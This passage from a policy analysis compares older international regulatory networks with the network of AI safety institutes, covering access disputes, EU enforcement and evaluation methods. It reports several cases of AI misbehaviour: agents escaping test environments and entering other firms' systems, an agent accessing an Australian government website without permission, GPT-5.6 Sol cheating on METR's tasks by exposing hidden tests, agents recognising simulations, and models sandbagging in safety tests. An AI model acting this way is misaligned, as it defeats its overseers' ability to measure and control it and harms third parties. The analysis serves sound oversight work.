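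The new members gained less influence than one might expect from their seats. Jones cites research showing that regulators from the older members still dominate the debate because they have more experts and longer experience of the negotiations. Membership also has a drawback, since the Committee grades its members' rules, while an outsider can adopt only the parts it likes without being graded.

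The Committee has a consultative group for dialogue with non-members, but Beck and colleagues found that it had little influence on the design of standards and that poorer countries were badly under-represented in it. Basel II included a simplified method for credit risk, designed with developing countries in mind, but only ten of the 100 jurisdictions in the 2018 survey used it, perhaps because a regulator that wants to look sophisticated has little reason to choose the simplified version. By 2019 the Committee had not updated the method to match Basel III.

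In November 2019 the Committee and the consultative group issued a joint statement on adapting the rules. According to the Bank for International Settlements, they accept that non-members may apply standards "broadly consistent with the principles" of the Basel text. A regulator in a non-member country can cite the statement to a minister who wants to copy the whole text, but it does not give non-members a larger part in writing that text.

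The Financial Stability Board (FSB) reaches about 70 jurisdictions outside its membership through six Regional Consultative Groups, where members and non-members discuss financial risks and the reform agenda. Officials told Jones's team that the groups gave them no meaningful influence over the design of standards and mainly dealt with problems in carrying them out. The published meeting summaries are not detailed enough for outsiders to check this. In 2014 the FSB considered letting each seat represent several countries, as at the IMF, but decided that this would make its discussions "more rigid" and instead gave more seats to the emerging economies that were already members.

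A medicines regulator outside the ICH can apply for a vote once it follows three of the guidelines. The regulators of Brazil, China and South Korea have all become members since the 2015 reform. They had to adopt some of the existing guidelines before they could help write new ones. The requirements are demanding for a small agency, but they are public and do not depend on the size of its market.

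### Receiving AI models that others have tested

A bank supervisor that adopts a rule written elsewhere still applies it to banks in its own territory and can change the risk weights. A government that hosts no frontier developer has much less control over an AI model. Testers abroad examine the model before release, and they choose which dangers and languages to cover and the passing score, if there is one.

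Those choices could matter a great deal, because a model that refuses in English to help someone make a poison might still answer the same request in Amharic. An institute that tests only in English would not detect this. A government can run its own checks after release if it has the computing power and skilled staff.

Many governments also lack an agency to do this work. A former G20 negotiator wrote in IPS Journal that only a few countries have an AI ministry, and that these ministries cannot investigate or punish companies. By contrast, countries that adopted Basel rules already had a central bank supervising the industry. Kenya is the only African member of the AI institutes' network, so most of the continent has no direct part in the group's work on common methods.

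In September 2026, Sunil Mehta, a former chairman of several Indian banks, and Richa Roy, a lawyer, proposed an International Institute for Regulatory Development that would "tropicalise" rules, meaning adapt them to fast-growing emerging economies. In *BRICS Summit is a moment for India*, they complained that Demis Hassabis and Bill Gates had called for new AI institutions without planning for emerging economies to be represented in them.

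The institute would have a permanent secretariat and cover AI, finance and climate risk. It would study how AI risks spread, using data from both emerging and rich countries, and keep a record of what regulators had tried, such as AI pilots in India's instant-payment system. It would also propose standards suited to different countries and have a formal channel into the FSB, the Basel Committee and bodies for frontier AI. India would host the institute, but membership would be open beyond BRICS, the group of emerging economies that met in New Delhi that month. Mehta and Roy asked the summit to set up a working group to prepare a charter for 2027.

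The proposal addresses a gap that Jones had identified: regulators in poorer countries have few places to develop joint positions and little research to support them. It would do less to give these regulators influence over standards. The FSB's regional groups were already a formal channel, but the people who wrote the standards could listen and change nothing. The institute would also need developers' cooperation to study closed models before release, and Mehta and Roy do not explain how it would get that. Its best asset would probably be evidence that richer countries lack, such as how models fail in languages and public services that those countries' testers seldom examine.

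### How some rule-takers gained a say

Countries that applied rules written by others gained most when their regulators became full members, as the eastern European nuclear regulators did in WENRA and the newer medicines regulators did in the ICH. Non-members in the Basel and FSB consultative groups had no vote and much less effect on the standards.

The existing members also needed something from the newcomers. After 2008, the richest countries could hardly claim to oversee world finance without China, India and Brazil. An accident at an eastern European reactor could have harmed its western neighbours. Small economies had less to bargain with, so Jones recommends that their regulators form their own club and make joint proposals.

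A seat on a standard-setting body was useful only to agencies with staff who could argue over the details, which is partly why the older members still dominated the Basel Committee after 2009. The FSB's regional groups spent much of their time on standards that the members had already settled. By then, a non-member could ask for help in applying a rule but had little chance of changing it.

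## Where the comparison with AI fails: legal powers and national control

Most countries that adopted the Basel rules had a bank supervisor with the power to apply them. Most AI institutes have no comparable power over developers, and nearly all the developers whose unreleased models the institutes test are American. The older networks also relied on their members' control of valuable markets, on some distance from foreign policy, and on sharing secrets that were mostly commercial. A 2026 dispute over which models British officials could test showed how much these conditions mattered.

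### Testing by consent

A nuclear regulator can refuse to license a reactor, and a medicines regulator can stop a factory's products at the border. The British and American institutes have no such powers and depend on developers' consent. The American centre's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, and a spokesperson said in May 2026 that they were continuing under updated terms (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

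Testing with developers' consent has produced useful work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's staff of about 100 had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested. They pass their results to the developer, which tries to fix the problems and reports back. The institute may have seen more because it has no legal powers, since a developer might show less to an official who could fine it.

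The arrangement is weakest when a developer and its testers disagree about a release. The British institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, roughly the same model with stronger guardrails, before their launch. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a House of Lords exchange from 16 June 2026 in which one member said that the institute had found ways around the guardrails before the launch, some of which could produce instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had gone ahead anyway. The member asked for a law that would let the institute delay or prevent a launch.

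The minister confirmed that the tests had taken place but did not respond to the claim about the release. She said that the government had advised companies on their defences and that existing sector regulators were best placed to manage the risks. The exchange does not show that the launch was reckless, because Anthropic may have fixed the problems the institute found. If it had not, British officials could have complained but could not have forced the company to act.

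As supporters of voluntary testing can point out, institutes do not need legal powers to agree on methods with their counterparts abroad, and this covers most of what the AI institutes' network has done so far. The older networks went further because their members could put an agreed method to use. A competition agency that agrees on a better filing threshold already receives the filings, whereas an institute that agrees on a better test still has to ask for access to the model.

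### What the EU has done with its powers

The EU is the exception, because on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m. The higher figure applies, so a developer with sales of €20bn a year could face a fine of up to €600m.

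On 24 August, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models fall into the Act's "systemic risk" category, which covers the most capable ones. It also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other firms' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers of general-purpose models in the EU, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative before August but now expected developers to have their documents ready.

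Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon about a second round of questions, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In its first letters, the office had asked companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release, both of which the Act requires. The companies had replied, and officials were analysing the answers. On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and entered other companies' systems, asking how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe.

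Virkkunen said that the companies had been reporting incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. She said the Commission always starts with requests for information and that investigations could follow.

Three months of letters is an ordinary start for a new regulator, but developers released several new models in that time. Nobody yet knows whether the Commission would restrict a model that European businesses already depend on. Other members of the AI institutes' network can't easily make use of the Commission's powers. The Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under a suitable confidentiality arrangement, but most of the other institutes are not regulators.

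### Developers in two countries

Countries in the older networks usually had firms in one another's markets. American banks operated in Tokyo and Japanese banks in New York. European, Japanese and American drug companies wanted to sell in the other two regions. A regulator that broke an agreement could expect the others to make business harder for its country's firms, which made agreements easier to maintain.

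The most capable models come from American and Chinese developers, and China does not belong to the AI institutes' network. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes Britain as home to no major developer. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American. Canada has Cohere and France has Mistral, both much smaller than the American leaders. The network's nine members other than the United States therefore depend mainly on American companies for the closed models they most need to test.

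Those nine do have something to offer. The British institute has more money and staff than its American counterpart, and developers get free expert testing, which probably explains why the arrangement has lasted. But the exchange is unequal, because the American government would lose only some test results if Britain stopped cooperating, while the British institute would lose most of what it exists to study if American companies did.

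The British government wants to reduce this dependence. The minister told the Lords that it was investing £1.6bn in British AI, with £500m for companies and £1.1bn for hardware, including up to £400m to buy new types of chip. She said the aim was to develop "technologies that no one else can do without". Such technologies would give Britain the kind of leverage that members of the older networks already had over one another. The Dutch company ASML has this leverage now because it is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The British hardware firms that the minister praised are still start-ups.

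Another member of the Lords, an adviser to Britain's national AI institute, the Alan Turing Institute, wanted a British model instead and thought it would cost millions of pounds rather than billions of dollars. Such a model might serve hospitals and government departments well, but at that price it would be unlikely to match the most advanced models, so it would give British negotiators little to bargain with.

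However, a country can influence an industry it doesn't host. Finland designed none of the large reactors it considered, but Areva had to satisfy the Finnish regulator because Finland was buying an EPR. Governments of countries without AI developers might have the same influence if they buy AI systems.

### Whether customers have leverage

A closed model runs on computers that the developer controls, so a government can order the developer to stop serving customers on its territory. The order is a serious threat only if the market is large and the government can accept losing access to the model. The EU has a large market, but an order from Kenya, also a member of the network, would have much less effect on a developer's sales. Any government that blocks the newest model also denies it to local firms, including those that would use it to find weaknesses in their software before criminals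 do.

Open-weight models make such an order less useful. According to the AI Security Institute, recent Chinese open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A government that bans a closed model may gain only about half a year before anyone can download something similar.

Models can also cause harm before they are sold. A bad medicine injures the people who take it, so a regulator can protect its public by keeping the medicine off the national market. But an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines accessed information on an Australian government website without permission, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The Australian government said it knew of no personal medical records that the agent had accessed. Mint's *White House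 wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that this happened during testing. Closing the Australian market to the model would therefore not have prevented it.

A large market can still give a government influence over what companies do before they sell a model there. Any company that wants to sell a highly capable model in the EU must report serious incidents and have outsiders test the model, wherever the company is based. OpenAI and Anthropic have answered the AI Office's letters, which is modest evidence that this works. But they could respond to heavier demands by launching later in Europe or not launching there at all.

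In 2026 the strongest pressure came from the seller's own government. In June the American government placed an export control order on Anthropic that barred foreign nationals from using its models Mythos and Fable. One member of the House of Lords said the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic withdrew the models entirely, and the minister said they were unavailable worldwide, including in the United States.

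The American authorities had acted after discovering a jailbreak, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, an Azerbaijani news report on the later dispute with Britain. The European Commission responded that security was a shared problem and that the measures should not discriminate against partners. The same report, citing the Financial Times, adds that Britain's Cabinet Office later ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models. Bank supervisors in the 1980s worried about weak foreign banks entering their markets, whereas these governments worried about losing access to foreign AI models.

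The American government had shown that it could control a frontier model at very short notice, but it did so through export law and the White House. Its AI centre still had no power to compel anything.

### The model Britain did not get

Late in June, the US government intervened again, this time before a launch, and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model in advance. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. The June executive order had promised a voluntary review process, but *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reported that, according to OpenAI's executives, the process did not exist yet.

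By August the government was also deciding which organisations could use both companies' most capable models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, which relied on CNBC's reporting. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Its announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The company said it was working with the American government to extend access to others, including partners abroad, as quickly as possible. The UK AI Security Institute had not received the model. Anthropic had never before left it out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British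 officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that the institute was in daily contact with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI launched that model in the same week as Mythos 5.1, but the two companies treated the institute differently.

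On 22 September Prime Minister Andy Burnham met President Trump in New York, where Burnham was promoting the British institute as a leader in AI safety. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems first. The official said that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

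On 11 October The Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. In London the next day, Narayan said his government had been working with Washington and the developers to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release, and that the institute was now evaluating the latest ones. He credited talks at the United Nations and a gathering of developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

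Much of this story still rests on anonymous sources:

| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| No organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 when it launched | Anthropic said that only American organisations had it, and de Zoete repeated this in his letter |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to make British testers wait | Unnamed sources told Politico, and an unnamed British official confirmed it to Bloomberg |
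| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied, but the company declined to comment |
| Washington withdrew the request | The Telegraph and Bloomberg reported it, while Narayan confirmed only that the institute could test the latest models |

British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. In his October speech, Narayan named only one model, Gemini 4 Argon. It belongs to Google, which was not one of the two companies in Politico's report, so the speech is weak evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed sharing.

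The evidence is better for OpenAI. On 1 December the institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the testers had versions with the safeguards switched off, so OpenAI must have cooperated closely. It is unclear whether the testers had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, or whether they ever received Mythos 5.1.

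The American argument has some merit. Whoever has a model that is good at breaking into computers can use it to find and repair weaknesses first, and the country that hosts the developer is an obvious place to start. British testing before release is also still possible if there is time for both it and the American review. If that review takes the full 30 days that the June order allows, British testers have ten days when the developer plans to release the model 40 days after finishing it, and none when it plans to release after 30.

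Britain had no procedure for contesting the delay. A securities regulator that refuses a request under IOSCO's memorandum has to give reasons and discuss them with the agency that asked. The mission statement of the AI institutes' network contains no such requirement. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic did not give the institute an explanation.

### Foreign policy

Officials in the older networks could often keep working while their governments quarrelled. A Russian official chaired the reactor-design programme for three years while Russia was suspended from the agency that hosts it. The dispute over Mythos 5.1, by contrast, began with companies and testers and within a month involved the White House, a prime minister and a king.

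The AI institutes have always been close to foreign policy. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, chose the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of foreign and defence ministers, to rename the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* ties the institute's work to risks to the British people and to the country's sovereignty. Some of its staff came from the intelligence agencies. In Washington, the body that reportedly asked the companies to hold back was part of the White House, whereas Britain's partner in the network is the American AI centre.

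Political attention also helped Britain. If The Telegraph is right, access returned less than three weeks after Politico's report, which officials at the two institutes could hardly have arranged alone. Politics also played a part in banking, where Congress pushed American regulators to seek the first Basel accord but left the details to supervisors. With AI, senior politicians were deciding which testers could see a particular model.

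Access that leaders restore as a favour can disappear again when they fall out. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how durable the agreement was, he said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reported. He added that he was very confident of being able to test the latest generation of models.

### Security secrets

The confidential material in the older networks was mostly commercial, such as a drug factory's processes or a reactor's pump design. Regulators usually set national security questions aside. For example, the European stress tests of nuclear plants left out deliberate attacks.

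AI institutes can't set national security aside, because deliberate misuse is a large part of what they test for. A list of the weaknesses that a model found in widely used software would be valuable to any hostile intelligence service. Before the June order, the American government briefed developers on a plan to give intelligence agencies a role in reviewing advanced models, according to Schwartz and Palazzolo, in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*.

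Governments do share security secrets with allies they trust. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, all members of the network, have exchanged intelligence with each other and New Zealand for decades through the Five Eyes alliance. Their officials already have security clearances and secure systems, so these four members could exchange detailed findings while the whole network worked on testing methods. But the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea would then receive conclusions without the evidence behind them. Even Britain, the closest American ally in the group, had no access to Mythos 5.1 when it launched.

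### The comparison with 1987

Basel also began with two dominant states. American and British authorities agreed on a capital rule in 1987, and other countries joined later. Optimists about AI could therefore argue that concentration is no obstacle and may even help, because fewer governments have to agree.

The two cases do have something in common. The US government has authority over nearly all of the handful of companies that develop the most capable closed models. If Washington set a demanding standard for testing, every country that used those models would benefit, whether or not it had signed an agreement. American policy can also change quickly. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* described how the Trump administration first removed its predecessor's rules on safety reviews, then within about a year and a half was blocking foreign users and reviewing new releases.

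The motives are different, though. In 1987 the United States wanted foreign banks to follow its rule because American banks were paying for higher capital and their rivals were not. In 2026 it restricted other countries' access to an advantage that American companies already had. It is also hard to name a second state that could take Britain's role. In 1987 Britain controlled one of the two markets that international banks needed, but today it offers skill in testing, which American companies need much less. China has developers close to the frontier, but the American and Chinese governments see each other as rivals in this technology.

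An American standard might not cover Chinese models or some American ones. In August the Trump administration was finalising a security review that would apply only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, and Meta and Nvidia also make them. Basel covered every internationally active bank in the countries that signed, so a bank could not avoid the rule by changing how it delivered its services.

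### Proposals for more than a network

Several proposals in 2026 called for governments to go beyond a network of institutes. In May OpenAI suggested an international body under American leadership that would include China. This proposal is separate from the company's talks with Anthropic and Google about an industry standards body. In September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued a statement supporting cooperation between governments, and a group of scientists followed with a letter in October.

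The proposals come from people in different positions. OpenAI would have to answer to such a body, but so would its Chinese competitors. Finland and Norway host no frontier developer, so without an international agreement they are likely to receive models on terms others set.

Including China would bring together the two countries with frontier developers, which the institutes' network does not do. It would also make secrets much harder to share. The American government reportedly wanted even British officials to wait for a new model, so it is unlikely to let Chinese officials see how that model breaks into computers. A joint body could start with less sensitive subjects, such as how to report incidents, but it would then have little more authority than a network.

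The International Atomic Energy Agency is the usual example of cooperation between rivals, since the United States and the Soviet Union both joined it in 1957. It has the legal powers that the AI institutes lack. But its inspectors mostly check that countries without nuclear weapons are not making them, and the countries that already had such weapons accepted only limited inspections of their own sites. An equivalent for frontier AI would have to inspect companies in its two most powerful member states, and the nuclear powers never accepted such inspections of their weapons programmes.

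Burnham's plan to seek common principles through Britain's G20 presidency is more modest. He has offered Britain as an "honest broker", and LBC reported that AI would be the presidency's main focus. On 30 November he said that AI had reached a "tipping point" and that frontier models were advancing much faster than anyone had expected, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). He has some industry support. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC that Britain was well placed to help lead work on safety guidelines.

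The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a text it adopted would cover all the leading developers' governments. The text would not be legally binding, and principles alone would not entitle British testers to see the next model. Because the G20 works by consensus, either country could also block the text. Trump has already dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

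## Where the comparison with AI fails: what is measured, and how

Even an AI institute that could demand access to any model would have trouble interpreting its test results. Bank supervisors agreed on a capital ratio they could calculate, and nuclear regulators reviewed designs that changed little for decades. Both could learn from past failures, and their tests rarely endangered outsiders. AI evaluators mostly lack these advantages, though the field is young and some of this may change.

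### An agreed quantity

A supervisor can work out a bank's capital ratio from its accounts and compare it with the 8% minimum. A drug company names the main outcome its trial will measure, such as the number of patients who have a heart attack within two years, before it sees any results. Regulators know what these figures measure, even when they disagree about whether a ratio is high enough or a drug is worth its side effects.

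The nearest equivalent in frontier AI is probably the 50% time horizon. To estimate it, testers give a model software tasks and note how long each takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the figure does not measure how long the model itself runs.

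METR (2026), the non-profit research group that developed the measure, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and got three very different estimates. METR's software detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model in the same setup. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained code that exposed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

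| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The interval for the middle estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work.

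Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves four properly, fails three and cheats on three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 40% of the time, so its horizon is below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 20 hours. If the cheating attempts are left out, the rate is four out of seven, or 57%, and the horizon is again above 20 hours. METR uses tasks of many lengths, but the same choice affects each of them. Leaving out the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

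How to score a model that steals the answer depends on what the test is meant to measure. Stealing the answer isn't evidence that the model can do a software engineer's job, but it does demonstrate a skill that matters to anyone worried about hacking. If a law held back every model with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol could be released under METR's standard method but not under the other two.

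METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. Under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's account before publication. Their review did not change METR's conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

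The estimates are also uncertain for reasons other than cheating. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

The Basel framework survived even though banks' own risk models also produced different results for the same assets, but the Basel Committee could fall back on its simple standard weights. The EU has a similarly crude measure for AI. Its AI Act presumes that a model belongs in the "systemic risk" category if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can count these fairly easily, but the count is only loosely related to the harm the model could do.

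### Whether institutes get the same result

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) used easy benchmarks because it wanted to study the testing procedure rather than the model. The school maths scores are percentages of correct answers. The reading scores, out of 100, measure how closely the model's answers matched the right ones.

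| Institute | School maths | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

Singapore's first maths score was 6.5 points below the American one, although both teams had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The three teams exchanged code, read the transcripts together, and found that their software extracted final answers differently and that they had set different limits on response length. After they fixed both differences, all three scores were within two points of each other.

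The gap of more than nine points in reading came from different prompting, not an error. The American team wrote detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, while the British team gave it basic instructions. The American score better shows how well the model can do, and the British score better shows how it responds to a plain request. The teams had to decide which of these they wanted to measure before they could say whether they agreed.

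This exercise is the best evidence that institutes can reproduce one another's work, and they found the error in only weeks. It was also about as easy as such a comparison can be, since anyone could run the model and the questions had known answers. Later joint tests involved answers that someone has to judge.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 test by every member of the network except the United States. The members gave two open-weight models harmful and borderline requests in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and then people who knew the language did the same. The model and the people disagreed on more than 5% of the answers in six languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Often, the judging model had accepted an answer that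 began with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

People sometimes disagreed with each other too. Four South Korean reviewers differed significantly in several cases, and some changed their minds on a second look. National law also affected what counted as harmful. One prompt concerned infringing the copyright of T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian reviewers pointed out that its copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

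Agents were even harder to judge. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports a later test by the same nine members. On tasks involving fraud and leaks of private information, the judging models' verdicts differed from people's in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and the language. Some tasks had no clear answer, and reviewers could not easily agree, for example, on whether an agent should send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

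The same exercise included hacking tasks, which a computer can mark, so judgement mattered less. But on one set of 79 tasks, the two models had mixed results on 45 and 39 tasks respectively, solving them on some attempts and failing on others. Two testers who ran each task once could therefore easily report different lists of solved tasks. Repeating each task up to five times reduced the uncertainty, but five more attempts made little difference, which is useful to institutes with small budgets.

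These exercises also provide less evidence about the whole network than the number of participants suggests. In November 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found only three published joint tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya progressed from labelling answers to writing tasks, but the published record does not show it running a model. The network has therefore not shown that all ten members would get the same result if each ran the test alone.

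### The latest agreed practices

When the members announced their common principles in February 2026, the American institute, CAISI (2026), called the consensus preliminary and noted that it reflected much of CAISI's own work, including a draft guide to automated benchmarks.

The full guidance followed in July. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators adjust their instructions on one set of questions and report results on another, unseen set. This prevents them from tuning the test until the model does well on the questions they report. It also recommends that they run each question several times, report the uncertainty, and check a sample of an automated judge's decisions against human ones. They should keep full logs so that others can find faults like the one that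 lowered Singapore's maths score.

The guidance covers a small part of what institutes do. It leaves out tests of agents, tests of safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person complete a dangerous task, all of which are central to pre-release testing. It also leaves out how to interpret results, although shared approaches to interpretation were one of the four aims in the network's founding statement. Some of these gaps exist because the guidance is meant for outside evaluators who are new to the work, and they are likely to start with automated tests.

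A network of technical bodies may still be best at developing shared methods, since members lose little by adopting them. The 2024 exercise also showed that institutes can resolve a disagreement without any of them having authority over the others. But the institutes have agreed on how to produce a measurement, while regulators in the older networks also agreed on how to act on the result.

### A product that stays the same

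A regulator's finding protects the public only if people use the product that the regulator examined. Drug makers normally have to tell the regulator about important changes to a medicine's ingredients or manufacture. AI developers update their models often, and their customers connect the models to files, websites and other software. Users also keep finding new ways to prompt the models.

The company that runs a model may change it to save money, by storing its weights less precisely or reducing how much text it can consider at once. The network's guidance warns that two providers may offer the same model with "materially different capabilities". It suggests comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap, but this comparison could miss a small change.

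The joint tests give mixed evidence on how much these differences matter. In the hacking tasks, taking away one of the agents' tools or rewording their instructions had no significant effect on success, but in the 2024 reading test, instructions mattered a great deal. Both exercises used older models than those now on sale, so neither reliably shows how sensitive current agents are to such changes.

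Safeguards further complicate the choice of which product to test. OpenAI gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without guardrails. Testing without guardrails helps show what someone who got past them could do, while testing with them shows what ordinary customers will encounter. An institute that reports only one of these results omits information that another government may need.

According to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026), the network's open questions in February still included how to evaluate whole systems rather than just the models inside them. Singapore's institute has since published a paper on this question, which AISI summarised in July. The paper recommends identifying the system's particular risks, building a realistic test environment, and judging the steps the system takes as well as its final result.

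Medical device regulators have a partial solution for software that changes. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer describe planned updates in its application and then make them without applying again. This works for a device with a defined purpose, such as finding tumours on scans. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and its developer cannot describe in advance everything customers will connect to it.

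### Enough time to agree

The United States first requested a bank capital standard in 1984, and the deadline for meeting it came eight years later. The revised guideline on clinical trials took five and a half years to reach its first final text. An AI benchmark can become useless much sooner.

In July 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI released Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, of which the best model solved about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on a corrected set of 43 problems. The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the problems could no longer distinguish between the best models.

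The two scores are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the corrections dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including the easier tiers. The corrections may explain part of the rise, but probably not most of it. They also show that even a benchmark from specialists can contain many mistakes. Epoch published the corrected set in June 2026, about three months before the test was exhausted.

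An international committee could take longer to agree on a benchmark than the benchmark stays useful. The institutes' network has partly avoided this problem by writing guidance on method, which doesn't make any particular test compulsory. The network tells evaluators to check whether a benchmark still distinguishes between the strongest models, and this advice will still apply when the current benchmarks are no longer useful.

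The network has also worked faster than most of the older ones. Its members discussed automated tests in San Diego in December 2025 and finished guidance by the following July. They saved time by building on an American draft and postponing the harder subjects. If guidance on agents takes another year, it may describe systems that developers have already replaced.

### A test that is safe and does not affect its subject

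Calculating a bank's capital ratio does not make the bank riskier, and a reactor pump cannot detect that it is being inspected. Some of the older fields have had problems similar to those in AI testing, however. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test, and Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. People wrote Volkswagen's software to do this, whereas AI models can pick up signs of a test without anyone intending it.

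The joint test of agents used simulated tools, so an agent could not send real money or submit a real form. Some agents' responses mentioned the simulation. One agent completed a task that involved creating a false identity, then advised the user to use "such simulations responsibly". In English alone, the reviewers found at least two such responses from one model and five from the other. These numbers are small, but they include only responses that mentioned the simulation.

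The network's guidance acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without any sign of it in the text, and that measuring this is an open research problem. Evaluators also worry about sandbagging, when a model performs below its real ability in a test. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (AI Evaluation Digest, 2026) reports that the International AI Safety Report points to evidence that some models have begun to do this in safety tests.

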